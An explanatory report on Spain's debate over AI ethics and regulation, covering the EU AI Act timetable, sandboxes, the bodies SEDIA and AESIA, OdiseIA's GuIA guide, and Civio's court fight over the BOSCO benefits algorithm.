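# OdiseIA, think tanks and campaign groups in Madrid: the Spanish debate on AI ethics and regulation

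## What laws and public bodies is the debate about?

The Spanish debate on the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) takes place largely in Madrid. The ministry responsible for AI has its headquarters there, as do many large Spanish companies and many of the organisations that publish on the subject, including OdiseIA, an observatory launched in 2019. Much of the debate is about one European law, when its duties begin, a scheme for testing AI systems under official supervision, and two Spanish public bodies.

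The law under debate is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Because it is an EU regulation, it applies in Spain without a separate Spanish law, but it leaves some tasks to national governments, such as choosing supervisors and setting penalties.

### How the AI Act sorts systems by risk

The Act mostly regulates what people use AI for, rather than how it works inside. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The Act bans the nine practices at the top level, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems, the next level, only if they meet strict requirements. They must be open about limited-risk systems, for instance by telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. The Act imposes very few requirements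 on everything else, which is most AI software. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT.

A system can count as high-risk in two ways. Annex I of the Act covers AI that is a product EU law already regulates, or a safety component of one. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and access to public benefits. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, gives hypothetical examples of both in an introductory guide for companies. Its Annex I example is an insulin pump that sets the dose itself. Its Annex III examples include a program that decides who receives welfare aid and another that estimates the likelihood that a complaint to the police is false.

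A program that ranks job applicants might read their CVs, compare them with the job description and with past hires, score each person and show the recruiter a top five. The European Commission's *Employment* page, a collection of worked examples, classes this kind of tool as high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it. This is because the scores are a main input to the decision, and a skewed score could push women or people with disabilities down the ranking. A tool that schedules interviews, or one that checks a candidate's bar membership against the official register, is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A tool that helps candidates rewrite their own CVs falls outside the category altogether, because the employer has no control over it. Roughly, the test is whether the software has a real influence on who gets the job.

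Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops the program and puts it on the market under its own name. The employer who uses it is the "deployer" and has fewer duties. AESIA lists the requirements for the system itself: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, event logs, transparency towards deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Four of these take up most of the discussion in Spain and elsewhere.

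Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to manage risks continuously, from design through to everyday use. The provider has to work out how the program could harm people, reduce those risks, test the result and repeat these steps as evidence comes in. For example, the provider might find that the program marks down anyone with a career gap, which would disadvantage parents who took leave.

Data governance concerns the data the program learns from. If a customer's past hires were mostly men, a program trained on them may learn to prefer men. The provider must therefore examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination. But checking whether a program disadvantages an ethnic minority requires knowing who belongs to it, and data protection law restricts the use of that information. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets out when a provider may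 use such data to find and correct bias. The provider may do so only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate. It must tightly control access to the data and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The technical documentation has to show that the system complies and give the authorities enough information to check. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to draw up. Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to build the program so that a person can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act also mentions people's tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, which is a realistic worry when a recruiter has hundreds of applications to get through in an afternoon.

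The provider of a hiring tool checks all this itself before the tool goes on sale. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body. An official supervisor may therefore not see a ranking program until employers are already using it.

### When the duties apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them less than a week before.

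The postponement began with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the Commission presented on 19 November 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that it would give companies with high-risk systems, such as software for analysing CVs, until December 2027 to comply. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the agreed date for high-risk uses. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved the deal in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered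 into force on 27 July.

This is the timetable as it stands in December 2026:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, and chapters on governance and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, but not the high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban, on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
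| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for every member state to have a sandbox running |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the regulated products of Annex I |

The official reason for the delay is that the tools for compliance were not ready. The most important of these are harmonised standards, technical documents that translate the Act's general wording into specific steps. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still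 in development.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the amendment's changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels had mainly gained time for itself. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment left those demands in place. This is largely right for the ranking program, whose provider faces much the same duties as before, but sixteen months later and with some relief on paperwork if the company is small. The amendment made larger changes elsewhere, adding the ninth ban and moving machinery to separate rules. People who want the protections have the opposite complaint, that job applicants must now wait sixteen more months for them.

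The high-risk rules do not cover a system already on the market when they begin to apply, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the European Union's amending regulation, one unit lawfully on the market before then is enough to exempt later units of the same design. A provider that lawfully sells one copy of its ranking program in November 2027, for example, can go on selling the same version after 2 December without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they were already on the market. The exemption may matter less in practice because software companies rarely leave a product unchanged for long, but much will depend on how supervisors interpret "significant".

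### What a sandbox does and does not do

A sandbox is a supervised programme in which companies test an AI system against legal requirements with help from the authorities. EPRS's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) traces the idea to British regulation of financial technology in 2016. Some financial regulators have relaxed their rules during sandbox trials, but that does not mean the AI Act does so.

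Article 57 of the AI Act sets the rules for AI regulatory sandboxes. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* gives an unofficial copy of the current text. In a sandbox, a company and a public authority agree on a plan for a limited period before the product goes on sale. The authority explains what the law requires, helps to identify risks and may supervise tests in real conditions. It keeps all its usual powers and can suspend a test if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce. At the end, it writes an exit report and, if the company asks, gives written proof of the work done. Other authorities must take these documents "positively into account", which may speed up later checks. The documents do not certify the product, so the company still has to show that it complies.

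Participants remain liable under EU and national law for any damage that the experiment causes to third parties. But if they keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith, no authority may fine them for breaching the AI Act. This protection from fines extends to another law only if the authority responsible for it took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance on that law.

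If the ranking program is tested on real applicants in a sandbox and turns out to reject older candidates unfairly, a rejected candidate can still sue. The AI supervisor cannot fine the company under the Act, provided the company followed the plan. The data protection authority can fine it for breaching privacy law, unless that authority was involved and had advised the company. Article 59 comes closest to relaxing the rules, by letting some public-interest projects in a sandbox reuse personal data from other sources under strict conditions. A commercial hiring tool would probably not qualify.

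Authorities must publish annual reports on their sandboxes, or summaries of those reports, but an individual exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree.

The Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox by 2 August 2026, as WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) noted. The Omnibus postponed the deadline by a year. Spain had already run its own trial, which closed in June 2026. The high-risk duties did not yet apply, so the companies taking part faced no fines under them and the trial could offer only advice.

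### SEDIA in Madrid and AESIA in A Coruña

Two Spanish bodies with similar names come up often in the debate. SEDIA, the Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, is a policy department in Madrid, within what is now the Ministry for Digital Transformation and the Civil Service. It ran the Spanish sandbox. AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, is the supervisor and is based in A Coruña, Galicia.

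Policy came first, with Spain's National AI Strategy of 2020, which devoted one of its six lines of action to ethics and regulation. The government later made the strategy part of its post-pandemic recovery plan, which it cited when it set up the agency.

*Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), published in Spain's official gazette, the BOE, contains AESIA's statute. It dates from August 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. The statute gives the agency the job of supervising, advising, raising awareness and training, for public bodies as well as companies. It also gives AESIA any powers to inspect and punish that European law confers. Other authorities keep their own responsibilities, so an employer with a ranking program could have to deal with the labour inspectorate as well as AESIA.

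The statute leaves two tensions unresolved. AESIA has its own legal personality and manages its own affairs, but the decree attaches it to the ministry through SEDIA, so the supervisor belongs to the same ministry as the officials who promote AI. The statute also requires the agency both to minimise the risks of AI and to strengthen its development. Neither point proves that AESIA would be lenient, but both make its independence a fair subject for debate, particularly when it supervises the state's own systems.

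The AI Act also requires each member state to set its own rules on penalties, within the Act's limits, but Spain's AI governance bill lapsed in October 2026 before parliament passed it.

The organisations that try to influence this law and these bodies are of several kinds:

- an observatory, OdiseIA, which studies the social and ethical effects of AI and writes guidance for companies
- a church foundation, which brings Catholic ethics to the subject
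- a policy institute, which analyses AI as a question for governments
- a business network, which speaks for companies that develop or use AI
- transparency groups, some of them in the coalition IA Ciudadana, which want to know what algorithms public authorities use and how
- an AI safety group, which worries about severe harm from the most capable systems

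## What is OdiseIA, and what have its guides and projects produced?

OdiseIA is a non-profit association in Madrid that promotes AI and tries to make its use ethical. The name is short for Observatorio del Impacto Social y Ético de la Inteligencia Artificial, the Observatory of the Social and Ethical Impact of Artificial Intelligence. Its most detailed work for companies is GuIA, a guide of more than 200 pages from February 2022. Its recent projects are mostly events, networks and campaigns.

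### How OdiseIA began

OdiseIA launched on 17 September 2019 at Google's campus in Madrid. Francisco Polo, then secretary of state for digital progress, attended, as did Rafael Rodrigo Montero, a senior official at the science ministry. Fundación Pablo VI, a Catholic foundation, described OdiseIA as Spain's first observatory of its kind and as an independent association of companies, universities, institutions and individuals. The foundation's director general, Jesús Avezuela, joined OdiseIA's board.

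Idoia Salazar, a founder and now the president, is a journalist who teaches at CEU San Pablo University in Madrid. Her co-founder Richard Benjamins was in charge of the responsible use of AI at Telefónica, the Spanish telecoms company. Mar Cabra, another co-founder, is an investigative journalist. The first board also included Ángel Gómez de Ágreda, an air force colonel who specialises in cybersecurity; Asunción Gómez, a professor of AI; and Mónica Villas, a former IBM engineer. The members the foundation named came from business, universities, journalism, the military and the church foundation itself, and none represented a trade union or a consumer organisation.

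Punt TIC, a Catalan public network, shared an early crowdfunding appeal to turn OdiseIA from an observatory into an independent association, with the slogan #SumateaOdiseIA ("Join OdiseIA"). OdiseIA entered the national register of associations on 22 September 2020, a year after its launch, according to BOE's *Resolución de 7 de mayo de 2026* (2026).

OdiseIA also signed an agreement with CEU San Pablo University to run joint research and training. Salazar and Avezuela represent OdiseIA on the four-person committee that follows the work, and two deans represent the university. Salazar also teaches there. Fundación Pablo VI reported that more than 150 experts had joined OdiseIA by the time of the agreement. Its institutional partners included the consultancy PwC, a lawyers' mutual insurer and the professional body of Spain's property registrars.

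### Who supports it now

OdiseIA has support from companies and takes part in a publicly backed programme, while small donors have given very little, at least recently.

PwC, Google and Microsoft sponsored GuIA. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, supported a hackathon that OdiseIA organised in February 2025.

The public programme is a May 2024 agreement between Red.es, a state-owned body under the digital ministry, and 20 organisations to set up an observatory of digital rights. The 20 include OdiseIA, several universities, the foundations of Telefónica and "la Caixa", and CERMI, which represents people with disabilities. The observatory's task is to promote the Charter of Digital Rights, a 2021 government document that includes a right to challenge automated decisions. An extension signed in April 2026 added as much as €623,000 to the joint budget for a congress, public events and a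 campaign aimed at young people. That sum, published in BOE, is for the whole programme, not just OdiseIA.

OdiseIA tried to raise money for a new foundation, OdiseIA4Good, on the crowdfunding platform Goteo. Goteo archived the appeal on 31 March 2026, with €172 from four backers against a minimum target of €33,000. Anyone who gave €100 could vote on the foundation's priorities for the year, and donors who gave at least €250 could have their name on a chapter of its work, such as health or justice. The appeal presented the vote to companies considering €2,500 as a way of "aligning support with corporate objectives". No company took up the offer. Even so, a foundation that means to give independent advice on AI would do better not to sell votes on its agenda to companies that may use or sell AI.

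Think tanks commonly rely on companies and public programmes, and this does not by itself discredit their work. GuIA gives an idea of what this reliance means in practice, since companies both paid for it and helped to write it.

### How the team made GuIA

OdiseIA launched GuIA on 27 November 2020 at an online event with Carme Artigas, then head of SEDIA, and speakers from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Telefónica. Benjamins argued for the project on the grounds that ethical principles for AI had multiplied, many organisations found it hard to know which ones suited their sector, and there was little shared experience of applying them day to day (Panorama Audiovisual, 2020).

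OdiseIA's *GuIA de buenas prácticas en el uso de la inteligencia artificial ética* was due in October 2021 but came out four months late. OdiseIA spent the first six months on strategy and received proposals from several firms to do the work. PwC offered to do it free of charge and started in June 2021.

The team began by collecting more than 150 sets of principles and similar initiatives from around the world, and analysed 27 in detail. Seven came from governments and intergovernmental bodies, such as UNESCO and the OECD; five from independent associations, including a global trade union federation; and four from private organisations. OdiseIA labelled the source of the other eleven "academics and independent professionals", although this group includes the European Commission's ethics guidelines and a toolkit from the British data protection regulator.

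The team drew eight principles from the 27 documents, choosing those the documents used most. Accountability and non-discrimination are prominent in OdiseIA's summaries of all four groups. Safety is prominent in three, and transparency only in those of governments and associations. This is a reasonable way to find common ground, but the principles are only the most used within this selection. The team chose the documents for variety and accepted that it might have left out relevant work.

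The review also confirmed a wide gap between high-level principles and their application, which Harvard researchers had found in 2020 when they compared 36 sets of principles. OdiseIA therefore added two layers to each principle. The first is the law that supports it, and the second is a set of tools and management procedures that a company can use to apply it. OdiseIA describes many of these down to the algorithm, but doesn't include the code.

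### From a principle to a tool

Transparency shows how the layers fit together. As a principle, it means that people affected by an AI system should know they are dealing with one and be able to understand its results. For the legal rule, OdiseIA cites Recital 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, under which information for the public must be concise, easy to find and written in plain language. Recitals only explain a law, and the binding duty is in Article 12 of the GDPR. A company may lose some goodwill if it ignores the principle, and it may be fined if it breaks the rule.

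A requirement to explain how a model reached a particular result is harder to turn into law. OdiseIA notes that legislators would have to require models to be explainable, to people inside the company or to an auditor, and would need a measurable standard for something partly subjective. An explanation that satisfies an engineer may mean nothing to a job applicant. Neural networks, which produce the most impressive results, are also the hardest models to explain.

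The provider of a program that ranks job applicants could use software to estimate how much each part of a CV raised or lowered the score. The employer would also need a procedure setting out who gives a rejected applicant an explanation, and when. Without one, the software would help only the engineers. The software's estimates are approximate, so even a clear explanation may not quite match what the program did.

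The guide also sets out what a company should do before it chooses any tools:

- It selects the principles that matter most in its sector. Robustness has priority in a factory, for example, and explainability in a hospital.
- It estimates the harm if the system goes wrong, from how serious the harm would be, how many people it would reach and how likely it is. A bad film recommendation matters less than a missed cancer.
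- It applies what OdiseIA calls "ethical AI by design", a combination of principles, staff training, a questionnaire, technical tools and a governance model that covers the system's whole life.

If an unacceptable risk remains after all this, OdiseIA says the ethical choice is not to use AI for that purpose. This is the guide's most demanding advice and the easiest to ignore. OdiseIA acknowledges that ethics sets a higher standard than the law but is voluntary, and it presents regulation as a necessary complement.

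Much of this resembles the AI Act's later requirements for high-risk systems. But the Act was only a proposal when the guide came out, and OdiseIA expected that companies would have to start adapting within two years, which proved too early. Following the guide in 2022 would have been useful groundwork, but a company could not use it today as a checklist for complying with the Act.

### A guide to the sponsors' own methods

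The obvious objection to GuIA is that PwC, Google and Microsoft sponsored a guide that presents Google's and Microsoft's methods as good practice. According to the contents page, Google's approach takes up 51 pages, Microsoft's 43 and IBM's 46, which together make up well over half of the guide. The discussion of the principles and the related law takes up 38. Three of the 27 initiatives behind the eight principles are also the sponsors' own.

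OdiseIA says it started with these companies because they are "the first link in the chain", making many of the products that other businesses use directly or build into their own systems. It adds that they have spent years developing tools and recommendations for ethical AI.

This argument has some merit. A small Spanish company that makes hiring software will probably build it on a large provider's cloud or models, and needs to know what that provider offers for detecting bias. OdiseIA also names its sponsors openly. IBM, which is not on the list of sponsors, has slightly more pages than Microsoft, so companies do not seem to have simply bought their space.

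Being first in the chain is a reason to describe these companies' tools, but readers also need to know how well the tools work, what they miss and what the alternatives are, and companies are poorly placed to assess their own products. The general chapters are not much more critical. OdiseIA describes the private organisations in its sample as "highly committed" to AI that benefits society, and thanks Google, Microsoft, IBM and Telefónica for understanding the need for ethical AI "perfectly". The approach also gives readers who learn to make AI fairer with Google's or Microsoft's tools one more reason to buy from those companies.

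The AI Act instead places responsibility first on the provider of the hiring tool, even if a larger company supplied the underlying technology. The provider can use the supplier's tools, but it cannot pass its responsibility on to the supplier.

GuIA is best read as an organised catalogue of what large technology companies recommended in early 2022, with a useful legal and ethical introduction. It does not independently assess the companies' methods.

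### The second phase and the use of the guide

OdiseIA meant the 2022 guide to be the first half of the project. It had already begun a second phase, working with more than 50 companies to adapt GuIA to ten business sectors. The second phase was arguably more valuable, because the first guide covered every sector at once and, by OdiseIA's own account, an insurer and a factory need to worry about different things. The companies' participation would show that they were interested, but not that any of them had changed a product.

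Telefónica is the clearest example of a company working on these ideas, and the guide presents it as a success story. Panorama Audiovisual reported that, at the 2020 launch, Telefónica's chief data officer said the company had published AI principles in 2018 and had since added staff training, technical tools, an ethics questionnaire and a governance model. The guide's "ethical AI by design" has the same five elements. This is probably not a coincidence, since Benjamins worked at Telefónica while helping to found OdiseIA. It suggests that the guide passed a large company's practice on to others, which is useful, but Telefónica cannot count as a company that GuIA changed.

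OdiseIA has kept looking for ways to reach businesses. Tecnalia's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in companies* (2023) announced a partnership on ethics and the law between OdiseIA and Tecnalia, a research and technology centre. The business school Advantere (2024) announced another partnership with OdiseIA, to train future managers. Such partnerships spread the message, and training was one of GuIA's stated aims from the start. A company that changed or dropped a system after following the guide's steps would be stronger evidence of influence.

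### From OdiseIA to OdiseIA4Good and OdiseIA4Human

OdiseIA4Good was first the name of a hackathon in February 2025, where teams spent three days on AI projects for vulnerable groups. Fundación Pablo VI hosted it, and King Felipe VI was honorary president. By October 2026 OdiseIA4Good had become an organisation with Salazar as president and chief executive. It describes itself as the "evolution" of OdiseIA and reports projects in Europe, the Americas, Africa and Asia. The older association still exists. It signed the Red.es extension in April 2026, and both names appear on the latest campaign.

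One of two announcements on 5 October 2026 was a National Network of AI and Digital Rights, a platform that OdiseIA4Good created with the digital rights observatory to map and connect those active in the field. The network is a visible product of OdiseIA's work on digital rights, but its usefulness will depend on what its members do together.

The other was OdiseIA4Human, which OdiseIA (2026) calls an international movement to turn AI from a threat into an ally. Its central idea is "human–human alignment". In AI research, alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. OdiseIA argues that before people ask this of AI, they must agree among themselves on which values to protect, what limits to set and what future they want.

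The argument is right that engineers cannot align a system with "human values" in general when people disagree about them, and that someone has to decide whose values count. It is less clear that agreement must come first. The EU's member states differ on a great deal, yet they agreed to ban social scoring. Some basic properties, such as stopping when the operator says to, are worth having under almost any set of values. If companies and governments took "before" literally, they could also use the lack of agreement as a reason to wait.

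The concrete plans in OdiseIA's announcement are mostly about work, and it does not propose any particular limit or law. A report will study AI's effects on jobs between 2027 and 2030 and look ahead to 2035. A competition will invite people to invent professions that combine human abilities with AI. The competition absorbs the existing GenIA prizes, which come from a university chair run by CEU San Pablo and the consultancy Deloitte. OdiseIA also plans an open international community and a summit on 23 February 2027 that will bring together research, practical experience and the competition's finalists.

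This is quite different from GuIA, which told companies what to check and when to abandon a system. A campaign can reach far more people than a technical guide, but it will be harder to tell whether it has worked.

### Salazar on the risks of AI

The optimistic tone was already present in an early essay about the observatory, in which Salazar wrote that education should help people overcome their prejudices about AI and concentrate on its real advantages and drawbacks. She has since become one of the association's main public voices and, according to Tech Show Madrid's *Idoia Salazar*, has worked on the government's sandbox.

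In September 2026, Salazar reversed the familiar warning about the danger of AI. Casado (2026), in *Idoia Salazar (OdiseIA): La humanidad desaparecerá, pero si no aprovecha la IA*, reported her view that humanity will disappear if it fails to use AI, because the world cannot deal with global problems such as climate change and health crises without the best technology.

The benefits she has in mind are plausible, and people can die if a tool that would have found their disease earlier is delayed. But "disappear" is a strong word, since climate change and epidemics can do enormous damage without ending humanity. Her argument is also no reply to people who fear AI itself. A technology can be both necessary and dangerous, as some people think nuclear power is, and needing it is then a reason to take more care over safety. For example, a hospital can use AI to read scans while the law imposes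 strict duties on the company that sold it.

When Salazar launched OdiseIA4Human, she said that people had been right to spend years talking about AI's risks and that society now had to agree on the future it wanted. Her warnings tend to concern how people use and understand AI. In December, Baena (2026), in *Idoia Salazar, directora del Observatorio de la IA*, quoted her as saying, "No AI loves you; it only calculates you." She warned that AI models can simulate empathy and affection, but that people should not mistake their answers for feelings.

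## What do Madrid's other organisations argue, and where do they meet?

OdiseIA mostly tries to persuade companies and the public. Several other organisations in Madrid focus more on the state, because they want it to regulate AI firmly or object to how it uses algorithms itself. The most concrete result so far came from a lawsuit over a discount on electricity bills.

### A duty on the state

Fundación Pablo VI, the Catholic foundation whose director, Jesús Avezuela, joined OdiseIA's first board, believes governments have a duty to regulate technology. Avezuela argued this in 2020, when OdiseIA presented its plans for the year at CEU San Pablo University. According to the foundation, he said that technology is hard to restrain because it crosses borders, but that the state cannot give up regulating it. He wanted the law to provide certainty and make technology serve the individual. The foundation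 added that only one of the 35 companies in the Ibex, Spain's main stock index, discussed AI and ethics in its annual report, which suggests that companies were doing little without pressure.

In 2025 the foundation published a longer argument, Calvo Salanova's *Los riesgos de la inteligencia artificial*. He argues that once a company has built a program, using it again costs almost nothing, so old problems such as lies, discrimination and surveillance can grow very large. For example, a telemarketing firm can ring millions of people automatically, while each of them has to spend time answering. He uses the same point against people who think existing law is enough. Trials are generally open to the public, but television changed what "public" meant, and broadcasters now need the court's permission.

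Calvo Salanova also doubts that human oversight, which the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, works in practice. He argues that people are bad at watching a very accurate system for the one error in thousands, so a doctor or judge checking its results will probably end up approving them without much thought. He concludes that if people do not want to delegate a decision to AI, they should probably keep AI out of it. This is stricter than the Act, and he may be too pessimistic about systems that make frequent, visible errors, or about recruiters who form their own opinion before they see the system's score. But he has identified a weakness in a safeguard that much of the law depends on.

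He is less reliable on the Act. He compares its rules for high-risk systems to the approval of medicines, with long procedures that favour large companies, but most providers will check their own systems. He also says the Act bans "black box" models, whose reasoning nobody can follow, for decisions such as refusing a loan. In fact, the Act classes credit scoring as high-risk and bans no particular type of model.

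Calvo Salanova saw no sign that anyone was about to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and he regarded conscious machines as science fiction. He still supported research on alignment because the possible harm is so great and today's systems need it too. AI has advanced a great deal since he wrote, which strengthens his case for the research and weakens his reasons for doubt. Little of the paper is specifically Catholic. It draws on philosophy and social studies of technology, and a secular reader could accept nearly all of it.

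### Voluntary commitments by companies

Forética, a business network in Madrid that promotes sustainability, prefers to work through companies' own commitments. It published a Manifesto for Responsible and Sustainable AI and ran an initiative for companies in 2024–2025. Its *Observatorio de IA Responsable* continues that work, and aims to encourage companies to commit to responsible AI, share knowledge about trends, rules and good practice, build alliances, and draw up a road map. Forética also works with the digital ministry and AESIA, and belongs to the network of a national programme on "green algorithms", which aims to make AI more sustainable.

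Companies can start on this without waiting for the high-risk duties to apply. Forética is also interested in the environment, which the AI Act barely covers. But none of the four objectives is a standard that a company could fail to meet. The provider of a program that ranks job applicants could attend every meeting and learn a good deal without changing anything. OdiseIA's GuIA is also voluntary, but it at least sets out when companies should abandon a system.

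### Civio and the BOSCO case

Civio, a non-profit in Madrid, combines journalism with legal action to make public bodies more open. Its best-known case concerns BOSCO, a program that the Ministry for the Ecological Transition uses to decide who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills.

The discount is small but matters to poor households. AlgorithmWatch's article *Spain* puts it at €85 a year for someone earning less than €940 a month, and €137 for someone earning less than €470. More than half a million people had their applications rejected. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reported that 1.1 million people received the discount, of the 5.5 million who were potentially eligible, although an earlier government had expected 2.5 million. Civio blamed the shortfall on the complicated procedure and the lack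 of information about rejections, as well as on the BOSCO software.

In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's source code, a description of its functions and the cases used to test it. The ministry did not answer, so Civio complained to the Council for Transparency and Good Governance, the body that handles such disputes. In February 2019 the council granted access to the technical documents and test results, but let the ministry withhold the code on the grounds that intellectual property rules protected it. Civio used these documents and results to show that BOSCO was turning down people who were entitled to the discount. It still wanted the code to check for other errors.

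Civio went to court and lost in December 2021 and again in April 2024. By then the government was also arguing that disclosure would be dangerous. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), the court accepted a government report claiming that people who knew the code could attack the ministry's systems, use them to mine cryptocurrency and even reach the tax agency's data. An expert from the National Cryptologic Centre argued that publishing any source code creates vulnerabilities.

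Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) sets out its appeal to the Supreme Court, which Civio filed after the two defeats had cost it €3,500 in legal fees. Civio compared a public algorithm to a regulation. Nobody holds copyright over a regulation, and people are entitled to know the rules that apply to them. Civio also argued that judges cannot check whether an automated decision is lawful without seeing how the program works. It added that even if some of the code was sensitive, the transparency law required the government to release the rest.

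The Supreme Court ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025. In the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1119/2025* (2025), the judges described access to public information as a constitutional right that people can exercise against public authorities. Civio (2025) reported their reasoning in detail:

- BOSCO makes decisions automatically and without giving reasons, and a single error in it can deny the discount to thousands of people.
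- The state's intellectual property deserves less protection here, because BOSCO is a public tool and not a product for sale. The government had also failed to explain what harm disclosure would do.
- Developers can generally foresee the security risks of publishing code and design for them. Outside scrutiny can also reveal weaknesses, as it did with Radar COVID, the contact-tracing app whose code the government had published.
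- The code contains the program's rules, and releasing it does not require releasing applicants' personal data.

Civio wrote that the ruling now applies to any public algorithm that affects citizens. This slightly overstates the ruling, because the judges required courts to weigh the specific risks in each case. BOSCO was also a favourable case for disclosure, because the law already sets out who qualifies for the discount, so an applicant would learn very little from the code about how to cheat. A tax office could argue more plausibly that people would use the code of its fraud detection program to avoid getting caught. But after this ruling, it would have to make that argument in detail rather than simply cite security.

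Civio won the case but was still waiting for the source code at the end of 2025, and it made enforcing the ruling one of its aims for 2026. The case files in Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* include the analysis of BOSCO's functions, the ministry's use cases and the ruling, but not the code. Such delays are common in Spain. Civio counted more than a thousand transparency rulings that public bodies had not obeyed between 2015 and March 2025, 324 of them in central government and 942 in regional and local government.

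The next dispute concerns an AI system closer to the AI Act's hiring examples, which Galicia's regional government uses to match unemployed people with job offers. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026) reported in September that the government and the region's transparency commission were refusing to share the model. Civio has appealed to Galicia's high court. The government and the commission argue that publication would cost them their return on investment, and they cite unspecified security problems. The security argument looks weak, because the Supreme Court gave little weight to unspecified security risks in the BOSCO case. The investment argument may depend on who owns the system and whether anyone intends to sell it.

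A victory in Galicia could also be less informative. BOSCO follows rules that people wrote, so a programmer who reads the code can see why it rejects someone. A machine-learning model learns patterns from data, so its code alone may reveal very little about why it ranks one job candidate above another. To check for discrimination, outsiders would also need information about the training data and the results, or a way to test the model themselves.

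### The promised observatory of algorithms

Lawsuits like these work only if someone knows that a program exists, so Civio also campaigns through IA Ciudadana, a coalition of civil society organisations. Since 2022 more than 40 organisations have written public letters asking the government to put rights, transparency and inclusion first when public bodies use algorithms.

One of their main demands is a public register of these systems. For each system, the government would publish technical information about how it works and the cases used to test it. Outside experts could examine the source code or, for machine-learning systems, information about the training process and data. Civio wants the register to be national and mandatory.

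The campaigners want the register to include simple programs as well as AI, and this is sensible. The AI Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably not apply to BOSCO. Civio's investigations in 2025 included several other systems that affect people's rights. Spanish prisons use a table of risk factors, unchanged since 1993, to help decide on temporary release. The police stopped using VeriPol, a program for spotting false complaints, in October 2024 because it lacked legal validity. Lawyers and researchers would have known from a register that there was a system to check, though not whether it was accurate.

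SEDIA seemed open to some of this. It had published Radar COVID's code and, according to campaigners, publicly supported them in the BOSCO dispute while other ministries refused all access. In meetings with IA Ciudadana in September 2022 and May 2023, SEDIA promised to develop an Observatory of the Social Impact of Algorithms (OBISAL), an idea already in the National AI Strategy. The observatory was to come under AESIA, and civil society would take part directly and formally.

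After the second meeting, campaigners were still asking the government to create OBISAL. AESIA has launched an Ideas Laboratory, which the digital minister, Óscar López, presented in A Coruña on 9 April 2026. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *La AESIA crea su Laboratorio de Ideas* (2026) describes an advisory committee of about 30 people from universities, the public sector, business and trade unions. The ministry did not mention OBISAL in the announcement.

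| | Promised observatory (OBISAL) | Ideas Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The social impact of algorithms | In its first year, AI's effects on women, children, disinformation and work |
| Who takes part | Civil society, directly and formally | Academics, officials, employers' bodies and unions |
| Link to AESIA | Would come under the agency | Part of the agency |

The organisations the ministry named include CEOE, Spain's main employers' confederation; DigitalES and Adigital, which represent digital businesses; and the two largest unions, UGT and CCOO. The Women's Institute, a government body, is a permanent observer. The ministry named no digital rights or transparency group, but it did not list all 30 members, so one may be a member.

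The laboratory is more than a forum for business. Unions represent many of the people a hiring program might reject, and fake sexual images of women are an urgent problem. But the laboratory does not do the job IA Ciudadana had in mind. None of its four themes covers the state's own use of algorithms, and its members are there to discuss and propose ideas. A group that wants to know why BOSCO rejected someone would still have to file a request and perhaps spend seven years in court.

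### Risks from the most capable systems

The newest of these groups is iaS, an AI safety group whose name stands for *seguridad de la IA*. It has its headquarters in Madrid and branches in Valencia and Barcelona. Its sponsor is BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

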